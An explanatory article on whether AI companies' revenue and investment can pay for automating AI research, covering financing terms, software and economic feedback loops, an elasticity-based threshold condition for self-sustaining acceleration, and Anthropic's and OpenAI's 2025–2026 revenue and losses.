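# Can AI revenue and investment pay for the automation of AI research?

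## How AI companies raise and spend money, and why it matters for AI research

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Building one takes enormous amounts of computing power ("compute"), along with data and specialised staff. The companies pay for these partly by selling access to their existing models and partly by raising money from investors who expect later models to sell for more. Some of that money goes into research on better models, and AI systems now do a growing part of that research. Whether AI can take over AI research and speed it up therefore depends partly on how much money these companies can earn and raise.

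### Where the money comes from

An AI company can get money from customers, shareholders or lenders. Customers subscribe to a chatbot or pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, as businesses that build the model into their own software usually do. Google and Meta can also draw on their advertising profits, an option that OpenAI and Anthropic lack.

Shareholders give a company cash in exchange for part ownership. The company doesn't have to repay them, and they gain only if it pays dividends or someone later buys their shares for more. The price of a new share therefore depends on what buyers think the company will earn years from now. Lenders must be repaid on a schedule, with interest, whether or not the company's models sell. They look harder at the income a company already has and at assets they could seize and resell. Money from shareholders and lenders is called external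 capital. Sometimes the investor is also a supplier, as when a chipmaker funds an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. This is called circular financing, and it can make demand for chips look stronger than it would with outside customers alone.

Revenue is what customers pay for the goods and services a company delivers in a period, before costs are subtracted. When a company grows fast, last year's revenue is out of date by the time accountants have added it up, so companies like to quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Suppose a company's monthly revenue climbs by $0.1 billion every month, from $1.0 billion in January to $2.1 billion in December. Its revenue for the year is $18.6 billion. Its run rate in December is 12 times $2.1 billion, or $25.2 billion, which is about 35% more than customers paid that year. Auditors check a company's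 annual accounts, but usually nobody outside the company checks a run rate before the press reports it.

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as salaries, compute and wear on equipment. Subtracting interest, taxes and other financial items gives net profit, or a net loss if the result is negative. Some of those financial items are changes in the estimated value of what the company owes its investors, so a net loss can be far larger than the operating loss without the company spending any more cash.

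Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply. Accountants spread the cost over the life of the asset. A company that buys $10 billion of chips with a five-year life pays the $10 billion now but records a cost of $2 billion a year for five years. As a result, a company's profits look better than its cash flow while it is expanding. If a company rents chips from a cloud provider instead, the rent is an operating cost, and the capital expenditure appears in the provider's accounts.

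### Where the money goes

AI companies spend much of their money on compute, which has several competing uses. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a finished model. Before committing to a large run, a company makes many smaller ones to find out which ideas work. These trials use experimental compute, which can far exceed the compute used for final training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Running a model after training takes inference compute. Every answer to a customer uses some, so an AI company's costs rise with its sales in a way that an ordinary software company's do not. The other large expense is staff, especially a few thousand researchers and engineers whom rival companies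 also want.

Many chips can be used either to serve customers or to do research. Serving customers brings in revenue this month, while research may produce a better model next year. Companies have to choose how to divide the chips between these uses, so rising sales do not automatically lead to more research.

### What automating AI research means

AI research is automated to the extent that AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers: having ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. At the low end, a model writes pieces of code on request and a human checks them. At a higher level, a system handles a whole assignment, such as building, testing and fixing the software for an experiment. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Benjamin Todd describes the progression in terms of jobs, from a junior engineer to a mid-level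 engineer and eventually to a top researcher who needs almost no human direction. A system at that last level would set its own research agenda, using the skill researchers call taste to choose which questions deserve compute and when to give up on a line of work.

Even partial automation changes how much research gets done. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones treat research as a long list of tasks. If machines take over half of the tasks, the same number of people can concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many researchers. But the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit overall progress.

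Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from automatability. They define AI research as automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Companies could still employ people after that point, because new practices spread slowly or regulators require them to.

Automation matters for finance because it would let companies buy more research labour by renting chips. Todd estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, and no amount of money will quickly produce another 10,000 of the same quality. He argues that if models could do the work of a mid-level engineer, the compute in existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions of engineers.

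### The economic loop and the software loop

Two feedback processes could connect better AI to still better AI, and arguments about the subject often run them together.

In the software loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make AI better. The amount of compute stays fixed, so the loop can run without sales or borrowing. The better algorithms increase algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. According to Todd, the loop depends on whether doubling research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the company can run twice as many digital researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can produce the next doubling. Otherwise, the process fades.

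In the economic loop, better AI earns or attracts more money, which buys the compute, data and staff that make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues note that the output in this loop can be a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. They regard the firm-level effects as "self-evidently already occurring" and point out that these could accelerate AI even while the wider economy hardly changes.

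Todd describes two camps. One, mostly from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects the software loop to produce an explosion in AI capabilities within 3 to 12 months of starting. The other, mostly economists, doubts the software loop and expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Todd thinks the software loop is more likely than not, but he considers the evidence for a loop through chip purchases stronger.

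The two loops also need different AI capabilities. The software loop needs only narrow capability that helps improve AI itself. The economic loop needs something customers will pay for, which mostly means capability that is useful across the economy. These categories overlap, since programming help is both a research tool and a product, and Cunningham and colleagues call their own division a strong simplification. In practice, the loops also support each other. Revenue pays for experimental compute, and without enough of it the software loop might stall. Better algorithms make it cheaper to answer customers' queries.

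Many writers call all of this recursive self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that some people use the phrase whenever AI contributes to its own improvement, while others use it only for fully autonomous growth. They and their co-authors instead ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers.

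### The argument in four premises

The case that the economic loop can pay for the automation of AI research, and speed it up, rests on four claims.

1. More capable AI earns more.
2. Earnings and expected earnings bring in capital.
3. Capital buys the inputs of AI research.
4. Those inputs, with AI doing more of the research, improve AI fast enough to outrun diminishing returns.

Todd gives an informal version. Suppose a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker. It could then bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. Running it continuously for a year would cost about $17,500 and could bring in $175,000 to $1.75 million. At such returns, investors would put trillions of dollars into chips. The additional chips would earn more revenue and train better models, which would earn still more. The example assumes a chip that can replace a knowledge worker, and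 each later step adds another assumption.

More capable AI would earn more on the scale of the example only if the seller could keep charging close to a human wage for work that costs $2 an hour. Competitors with similar chips would have a strong incentive to undercut that price. In the notes to the annotated edition, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd grants that competition and the declining usefulness of each additional AI worker could push revenue down. He answers that AI is still a small part of the economy, with many uses left, and that a few leading companies can charge well as long as rapid progress keeps their models ahead of cheaper ones. This is somewhat circular, because high revenue is also supposed to explain the rapid progress. But the example leaves a wide margin. Todd roughly estimates that half of AI chips serve users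 and half do training, so each chip serving users has to earn about $4 an hour to pay for both. A price of $20 an hour could fall by 80% and still cover that.

The premise about capital adds an assumption about timing. Companies order chips and data centres before the customers exist, whereas in the example the chip's earnings seem to pay for the next chip. Someone therefore has to believe that customers will pay $20 an hour before any have done so. Those expectations can let companies spend revenue years before they earn it. They can also collapse while the models are still improving, if investors decide that the profits will go to customers or rival firms.

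Capital can buy more of the inputs to research when the purchases are small. One firm can double its order of chips without much effect on their price, and Cunningham and colleagues build this into their firm-level version of the loop. It is less clear that this holds when every firm doubles its order at once. AI data centres use about 1% of electricity, according to 80,000 Hours. If that amount doubled every year, within about eight years the industry would need to add as much generating capacity in a single year as exists today. Todd is encouraged by the history of semiconductors, where a doubling of investment went with a roughly fivefold rise in computing power. But that figure reflects decades of research into chip technology, whereas a company that doubles its spending on chips this year gets at most twice as many chips.

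The argument depends most on the last premise, which the chip example supports least. A customer pays $20 for an hour of competent work whether or not the previous hour's work was similar. Research is different because easy discoveries run out. An AI company's sales, funding and stock of chips could all grow while each new model took more effort than the one before. The loop would then still finance AI research and automate much of it, but progress would be steady or slowing.

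### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that a machine might help to write its own programs. I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in 1965 and published in 1966. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. An early section of the paper discusses the value of such machines, but the mechanism Good describes doesn't involve money. It also leaves out diminishing returns, which is why Cunningham and colleagues reject the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

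Half a century later, Yudkowsky (2013) restated Good's thesis in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The terms come from investing, but the machine reinvests thought and computing power.

Aghion and colleagues (2017) put the idea into a standard model of economic growth. People save part of what the economy produces, the savings become capital, and capital does the automated share of the tasks in both production and research. New ideas then raise output, which adds to savings. They showed that growth can explode even if machines do only half of the tasks in production and half in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. (Jones's corrected copy of the paper marks the last step of the original proof as wrong and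 credits Phil Trammell with a sound one.) But if the human tasks are essential and machines cannot substitute for them, growth does not explode until machines do everything. The model also assumes that a constant share of output goes into capital, regardless of how much investors expect AI to earn.

In 2023, Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* modelled AI development, with capabilities rising continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. According to a review, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Epoch AI, a research group, later built GATE, a model in which reinvestment drives growth. Todd reports that GATE starts with AI that can do 10% of economically important tasks and, under its default assumptions,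 projects that world output will double within five years as revenue is reinvested in computer hardware.

These are models of whole economies or of the technology in general. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) let the same equations describe one company, with its revenue replacing GDP. They derive how strong the links between capability, revenue, compute and research would have to be for the acceleration to sustain itself.

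## When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the feedback must be to overcome diminishing returns. They start with a standard economic model of research and add one kind of feedback at a time, ending with feedback through money.

### Research with diminishing returns

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, research raises algorithmic efficiency (A), which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

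How much A rises in a year depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how high A already is:

improvements per year = L^λ × A^s

The exponents λ and s are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, all else equal. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the research staff yields only about 41% more improvements, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work.

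The other exponent, s, determines whether progress can speed up with a fixed staff. If s is 0, researchers add the same amount to A every year, however advanced the field is. A might go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, so its growth rate would fall from 100% to 50% to 33%. The growth rate stays constant only if s is 1, and it rises only if s is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that s is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that research doesn't accelerate without some other feedback.

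With s below 1, steady progress needs a growing research effort. Suppose a company expands its staff fast enough that, if A stayed fixed, it would make 10% more improvements each year than the year before. The growth rate of A then settles at 10% divided by (1 − s), which is 10% a year if s is 0, but 5% if s is −1, where each advance makes the next one harder to find.

### When AI does some of the research

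The next version adds AI capability, C, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. In this version, AI contributes to research alongside people, which creates what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. This is the formal version of the software loop.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% rise in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%, then a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 2 × 0.3, or 0.6%. Because the elasticities multiply, a single low one weakens the whole loop, and a single zero stops the feedback entirely.

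Multiplying the elasticities also avoids the problem that capability has no natural unit. If someone replaced every capability score with its square, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency would double and the elasticity of research to capability would halve, so their product would stay the same. An elasticity that involves capability therefore means little on its own until someone fixes the scale.

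Progress accelerates by itself if s plus the strength of the core loop exceeds 1. If s is 0.2 and the core loop's strength is 0.6, the total is 0.8, and the growth rate of A falls by about 13% each time A doubles. If the total were 1.2, the growth rate would rise by about 15% with each doubling. So crossing the threshold does not suddenly make progress very fast. Full automation of research also does not guarantee a total above 1.

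The link from capability to research is the hardest to measure. In METR's research note *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call it the most uncertain relationship in the model. Its strength depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones and on what happens to research when one input grows much faster than the others.

### When AI also pays for compute and data

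The last version adds economic output, Y, which can stand for a company's revenue or a country's GDP. More capable AI raises output, which pays for four inputs. Training compute and data raise capability directly. Experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers speed up the search for better algorithms.

The full condition has eight elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues write each as an ε with two subscripts, but single letters are easier to follow.

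| Letter | When this rises by 1% | this changes by the given percentage |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | algorithmic efficiency | capability |
| *r* | capability | algorithmic improvements per year |
| *s* | algorithmic efficiency | algorithmic improvements per year |
| *y* | capability | output |
| *t* | training compute | capability |
| *d* | data | capability |
| *e* | experimental compute | algorithmic improvements per year |
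| *i* | inference compute used for research | algorithmic improvements per year |

AI progress then accelerates by itself when

*ra* / (1 − *s*) + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *ya*(*e* + *i*) / (1 − *s*) > 1

The expression *ra* / (1 − *s*) represents the core loop, adjusted for diminishing returns. The expression *y*(*t* + *d*) represents the indirect economic loops, in which capability brings in money for training compute and data, which raise capability without new algorithms. The remaining expression represents the direct economic loops, in which the money pays for experiments and AI research labour, which raise capability by producing better algorithms.

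The three parts are added together, so money can make up for a weak core loop. If the core loop has a strength of 0.7, the economic loops need to contribute only a little over 0.3. But both economic loops are multiplied by *y*, so if more capable AI earned nothing extra, both would be zero, however useful compute and data might be.

The indirect loops don't contain *a* or *r*, unlike the rest of the formula. If *y*(*t* + *d*) exceeded 1 by itself, progress would accelerate even if AI contributed nothing to research, because the company would earn enough from each model to build a sufficiently larger one.

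### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the core loop have a strength of 0.5. Let the elasticities of capability to training compute and data add up to 0.6, and those of research to experimental and inference compute add up to 0.4. Let a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raise capability by 1%, so *a* is 1, and let *s* be 0. The condition becomes

0.5 + 0.6*y* + 0.4*y* > 1

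The left side is 0.5 + *y*, so the loop sustains itself only when *y*, the elasticity of output to capability, exceeds 0.5.

To see why, suppose that capability is growing by 10% a year and ask how much growth the resulting inputs could support.

| | *y* = 0.2 | *y* = 0.5 | *y* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output, and so of compute and data | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Capability growth from AI's help with research | 5% | 5% | 5% |
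| Capability growth from experimental and inference compute | 0.8% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Capability growth from training compute and data | 1.2% | 3% | 4.8% |
| Total capability growth supported | 7% | 10% | 13% |

With *y* at 0.2, growth of 10% produces only enough inputs for growth of 7%, so progress slows. With *y* at 0.8, the inputs support growth of 13%, so progress speeds up. At 0.5, the growth rate stays constant.

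Since *a* is 1 here, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency means a tenfold gain in capability. With an elasticity of 0.5, output must then rise by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. A young company's revenue could plausibly grow that much, but if output is measured as GDP, the whole economy would have to roughly triple.

The threshold is sensitive to diminishing returns. If *s* were −1 with the other elasticities unchanged, the core loop would contribute 0.25 and the direct economic loops 0.2*y*. The left side would be 0.25 + 0.8*y*, and *y* would have to exceed about 0.94 for the loop to sustain itself.

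A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. If *s* is again 0 and hiring alone would raise capability by 3% a year, the core loop without reinvestment increases that growth to 6%. Reinvestment with *y* at 0.2 brings it to 10%, and with *y* at 0.4 it reaches 30%. In general, capability's growth rate equals the growth from outside the loop divided by one minus the loop's total strength. So revenue could pay for much faster AI research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. If hiring stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

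Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) illustrate this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that only experimental compute limits algorithmic research, which rules out a self-sustaining software loop. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that AI completes with a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months while OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially. Under their assumptions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

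Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, a given percentage increase in compute should raise the time horizon by about the same percentage everywhere. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after the researchers corrected for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. The fit covered about four orders of magnitude, but it used only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider the test decisive.

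They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. They present the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the dates depend on a trend that ended in 2025. But the equations above imply more generally that a funding slowdown would eventually slow AI progress by the same proportion, even if AI does help with research, as long as the total feedback stays below the threshold and compute is the only outside input that is growing.

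### What the condition takes for granted

The condition assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output, so when output rises by 10%, purchases of training compute, experimental compute, inference compute and data each rise by 10%. This follows the growth model of the economist Robert Solow, in which a society invests a constant share of its output. If output rose by 10% but purchases rose by only 5%, both economic parts of the formula would be half as large, and the threshold in the example would rise from 0.5 to 1.

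For an AI company, the link could be stronger or weaker than one-for-one. Cunningham and colleagues note that these companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. They suggest that Y could instead stand for the budget itself, so that *y* measures how much additional money a more capable model brings in through sales and fundraising combined. A model that impressed investors could then raise *y* before it had many customers. This elasticity is probably less stable than one based on sales alone.

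Spending more may also fail to produce proportionally more compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes adjustment costs for this reason, which make it more expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly than slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a construction time of one to three years for a very large data centre. Meta's Hyperion cluster, planned to use more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years, but xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days.

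A fixed delay would slow each turn of the loop without changing the threshold. In the example, capability growth of 10% would still lead to enough compute for the next 10%, but later. Delays that lengthen as the projects grow are more damaging, because each increase in spending takes longer to have an effect.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe two processes that are both necessary for building a model, only one of which AI helps to improve. Suppose each accounts for half of the compute cost. If AI makes one process 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls to 50.5% of its original level, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. Another hundredfold improvement in that process would barely reduce the total. The condition might therefore hold while AI was improving the first process and fail afterwards. They call this a growth spurt.

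A company with rising revenue can prevent some of these failures by buying more compute for its AI researchers' experiments, but it can less easily buy research judgement that neither its staff nor its models have.

An extreme case in the appendix shows how money could become essential. Suppose that better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them, so that once A is ahead of compute, capability depends on the square of training compute and no longer on A. The core loop and the direct economic loops then drop to zero, because better algorithms no longer raise capability. Leaving data aside, the condition becomes 2*y* > 1, and meeting it depends on whether more capable AI pays for more training compute. The paper does not claim that AI works this way. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, but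 developers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

Nobody has yet estimated the full condition. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calibrate the core loop, which they find too weak at present to sustain itself. They leave the economic loops, which they expect to be slower, to future work. The economic loops add five elasticities to those in the core loop, and there is little direct evidence on how strongly output responds to capability. The formula shows which quantities matter and how they combine, but it cannot yet be used to determine whether the economic loops would bring AI progress past the threshold.

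### Feedback between several kinds of research

Several kinds of research improve AI, not just the one considered so far. Better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers develop software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive.

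Two sectors that speed up each other's progress can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% advance in software raises the rate of further software improvement by 0.4%, and that chips have the same effect on chips. Each sector's progress would slow down on its own, because 0.4% is well below the 1% needed to sustain it. Now suppose that a 1% advance in either sector also raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.7%. When both sectors advance by 1%, each one's rate of improvement rises by 1.1%, so both accelerate. If each sector raised the other's rate by only 0.5%, the total would be 0.9% and both would slow down.

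Real sectors are not so symmetrical, so the totals alone are not enough. The general method is to put the elasticities into a matrix with a row and a column for each quantity that accumulates. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the overall strength of the feedback when all the quantities grow together, and growth accelerates if this eigenvalue exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues use this result from Davidson and colleagues to derive their three-part condition. The quantities that accumulate in their case are algorithmic efficiency, the three kinds of compute, and data.

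In this framework, automation can offset diminishing returns to ideas. Better technology does not produce more human researchers, but once machines do the research, higher output can buy more of them, and an advance in one sector can make the machines in another more productive. Davidson and colleagues call these the economic and technological feedback loops. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the combined strength of the two loops overcomes diminishing returns.

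They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the model reached a singularity within six years, meaning that a quantity in its equations became infinite. Nothing in a real economy can become infinite, so the result is better read as very fast growth up to some limit that the model leaves out. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

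The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast from today's level of automation, and it leaves open who would pay to reach full automation. It suggests that even slight automation outside software may matter a great deal, because it lets progress in software feed into the rest of the network. The result is therefore compatible with the weak core loop that Cunningham and colleagues find at present.

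### One company's revenue and a whole economy's output

The elasticity *y* could be large for one company's revenue and close to zero for GDP.

AI companies' revenue has recently grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. These figures are run rates, not audited annual revenue. The latest is still only about a thousandth of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year, so the two companies could grow several times over with little visible effect on GDP statistics.

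GDP need not rise by as much as AI companies' revenue. If a business cancels a $1 million software contract and spends the money on AI, an AI company's revenue rises by $1 million, but GDP rises only if the business gets more done as a result. Compute can also shift from one user to another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute is probably used outside frontier companies, so a frontier company can outbid other users and expand its compute faster than the world's total supply grows.

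Data centre construction counts towards GDP as investment. Epoch AI puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year. But this money is going into AI, and it would raise GDP for a while even if the finished data centres earned nothing. An economy-wide loop would sustain itself only if AI raised the output of the rest of the economy.

So far, there is little sign of that. In the worked example, GDP would need an elasticity of more than 0.5. Had it been 0.5 since 2019, the 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency alone would have multiplied GDP by about 26. The elasticity could rise later, when AI can do whole jobs, but there is no past evidence for a value near 0.5. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives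 expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

A company's loop cannot stay separate from the wider economy indefinitely. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled every year from $105 billion, it would exceed today's world output within six years. Growth has to slow well before that. Epoch AI gives the usual argument that growth will slow as the companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, which have hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. By then, an AI company has fewer budgets left to win from other suppliers, so further growth depends mainly on its customers producing more, because only then can they pay more.

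The supply of compute imposes a similar limit once a company is no longer a small buyer. A company with 10% of the world's AI chips could increase its stock at most tenfold by acquiring all the rest. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would require the overall build-out to accelerate, and that at present levels of spending this would take "dramatic economic changes".

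The cost of a single model could make the company depend on the wider economy even sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected, based on trends as of September 2025, that the largest models of 2030 would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. It argues that such an investment might be justified if AI can automate significant tasks in the economy. Cunningham and his co-authors also mention that companies could "run out of GDP", meaning that productivity grows too slowly to support continued investment in AI research.

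How long the company-level loop can run depends on how large the two companies' revenue can become. A limit of 5% of a $100 trillion world economy, chosen only for illustration, would be $5 trillion a year. Revenue would grow from $105 billion to that limit in about three and a half years if it tripled annually, or a little under three years if it quadrupled. That might be long enough to pay for a large part of the automation of AI research. If the core loop had passed the threshold by then, progress could keep accelerating without further growth in revenue. If it had not, growth in research spending would slow unless AI started raising output across the economy.

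## Whether more capable AI earns more money

The first premise is that more capable AI earns more. AI companies' revenue has risen steeply as their models have improved, but the companies were also signing up resellers and adding data centres. The strength of the economic loop depends on how much of the revenue came from better models.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and slightly more than that in the first three months of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers the amended filing of 2 November.

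The table below combines these figures with the 2025 figures in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and two quarterly figures from investor documents described by Fortune (2026). Revenue for the first and last quarters of 2025 comes from subtraction.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
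| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, but they allow companies to leave the interim quarters unaudited.

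Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. But growth had also fallen to 48% in the last quarter of 2025, and revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. Even if growth stayed at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, which used preliminary figures, reported that several backers had hoped for more, expecting a run rate above $100 billion by the end of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the run rate at about $74 billion. Someone who attended Anthropic's investor presentation said the company expected $110 billion by year-end. Reaching that from $74 billion would take another quarter of nearly 50% growth.

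Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. Two customers provided a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to The Indian Express. Its five largest customers provided 36% in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third. The top five roughly doubled their spending between those quarters, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while all other customers more than quadrupled theirs. According to Sacra, a technology research firm, customers who spent at least $100,000 in the year to September provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total. There were more than 11,900 of these customers, and they spent about $2.2 million each on average.

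Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for much of its revenue. Businesses can buy Claude through their cloud accounts with these companies, and such sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, up from 11% in 2023. All three companies also build or sell competing models.

### Explanations for the slower quarter

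Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter mainly to the quality of its models relative to rivals. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, customers worried about data retention with another model, Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he thinks growth will probably pick up in the fourth quarter. Business Standard also cites cheaper Chinese models and two large customers, Meta and Microsoft, that now use more in-house tools.

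If customers choose an AI model mainly because it is better than its competitors, the company with the better model wins the sales and earns more. It is less certain that more capable AI raises revenue for the whole industry. When every company's models improve by the same amount, no company gains an advantage, and combined revenue rises only if customers decide to spend more on AI.

Some analysts think customers have become less willing to do so. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that they blame cooling demand from businesses and a price war with OpenAI. It also cites a survey of almost 400 companies by the firm Mavvrik, in which one in four had delayed or cancelled AI projects. However, Mavvrik ran the survey in April and May, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% that quarter. The cancellations may still have hurt sales later.

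Anthropic also gave up some revenue deliberately. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Business Standard attributes this revenue to distillation, in which developers train their own models on the outputs of a better one, and reports that Anthropic cut it back substantially in the third quarter. The effect is too small to explain much of the slowdown. Even if 7% of second-quarter revenue came from such customers and all of it disappeared in the third quarter, revenue from everyone else would have grown by about 58%, still far below 144%.

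A shortage of chips may have held back sales too. Anthropic wrote in its filing, as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, that "customer demand exceeds available compute". If so, revenue partly depends on how many chips the company could obtain, and a better model would not immediately bring in more money. But Anthropic also cut its prices, according to Business Standard, and a seller with too little to sell would normally raise them. Perhaps Anthropic lacked capacity for only some of its models and had too few customers for others, or serving customers had become cheaper.

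### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only through a leak. Zitron (2026) published figures from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified those figures. Jacobs reported in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, while the operating loss rose from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion. The 2025 net loss of about $38.5 billion includes a large one-time accounting charge.

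OpenAI's figures for 2026 are unaudited and come from documents it gave investors. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was about 3 cents per dollar.

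Both companies sell frontier models, so capability alone cannot explain such a difference. Part of it comes from who uses their products. OpenAI has about 100 million paying users, only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest cost money to serve and bring in little, although OpenAI has begun to show them advertisements. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now provide more than half of its revenue, according to its president, Greg Brockman.

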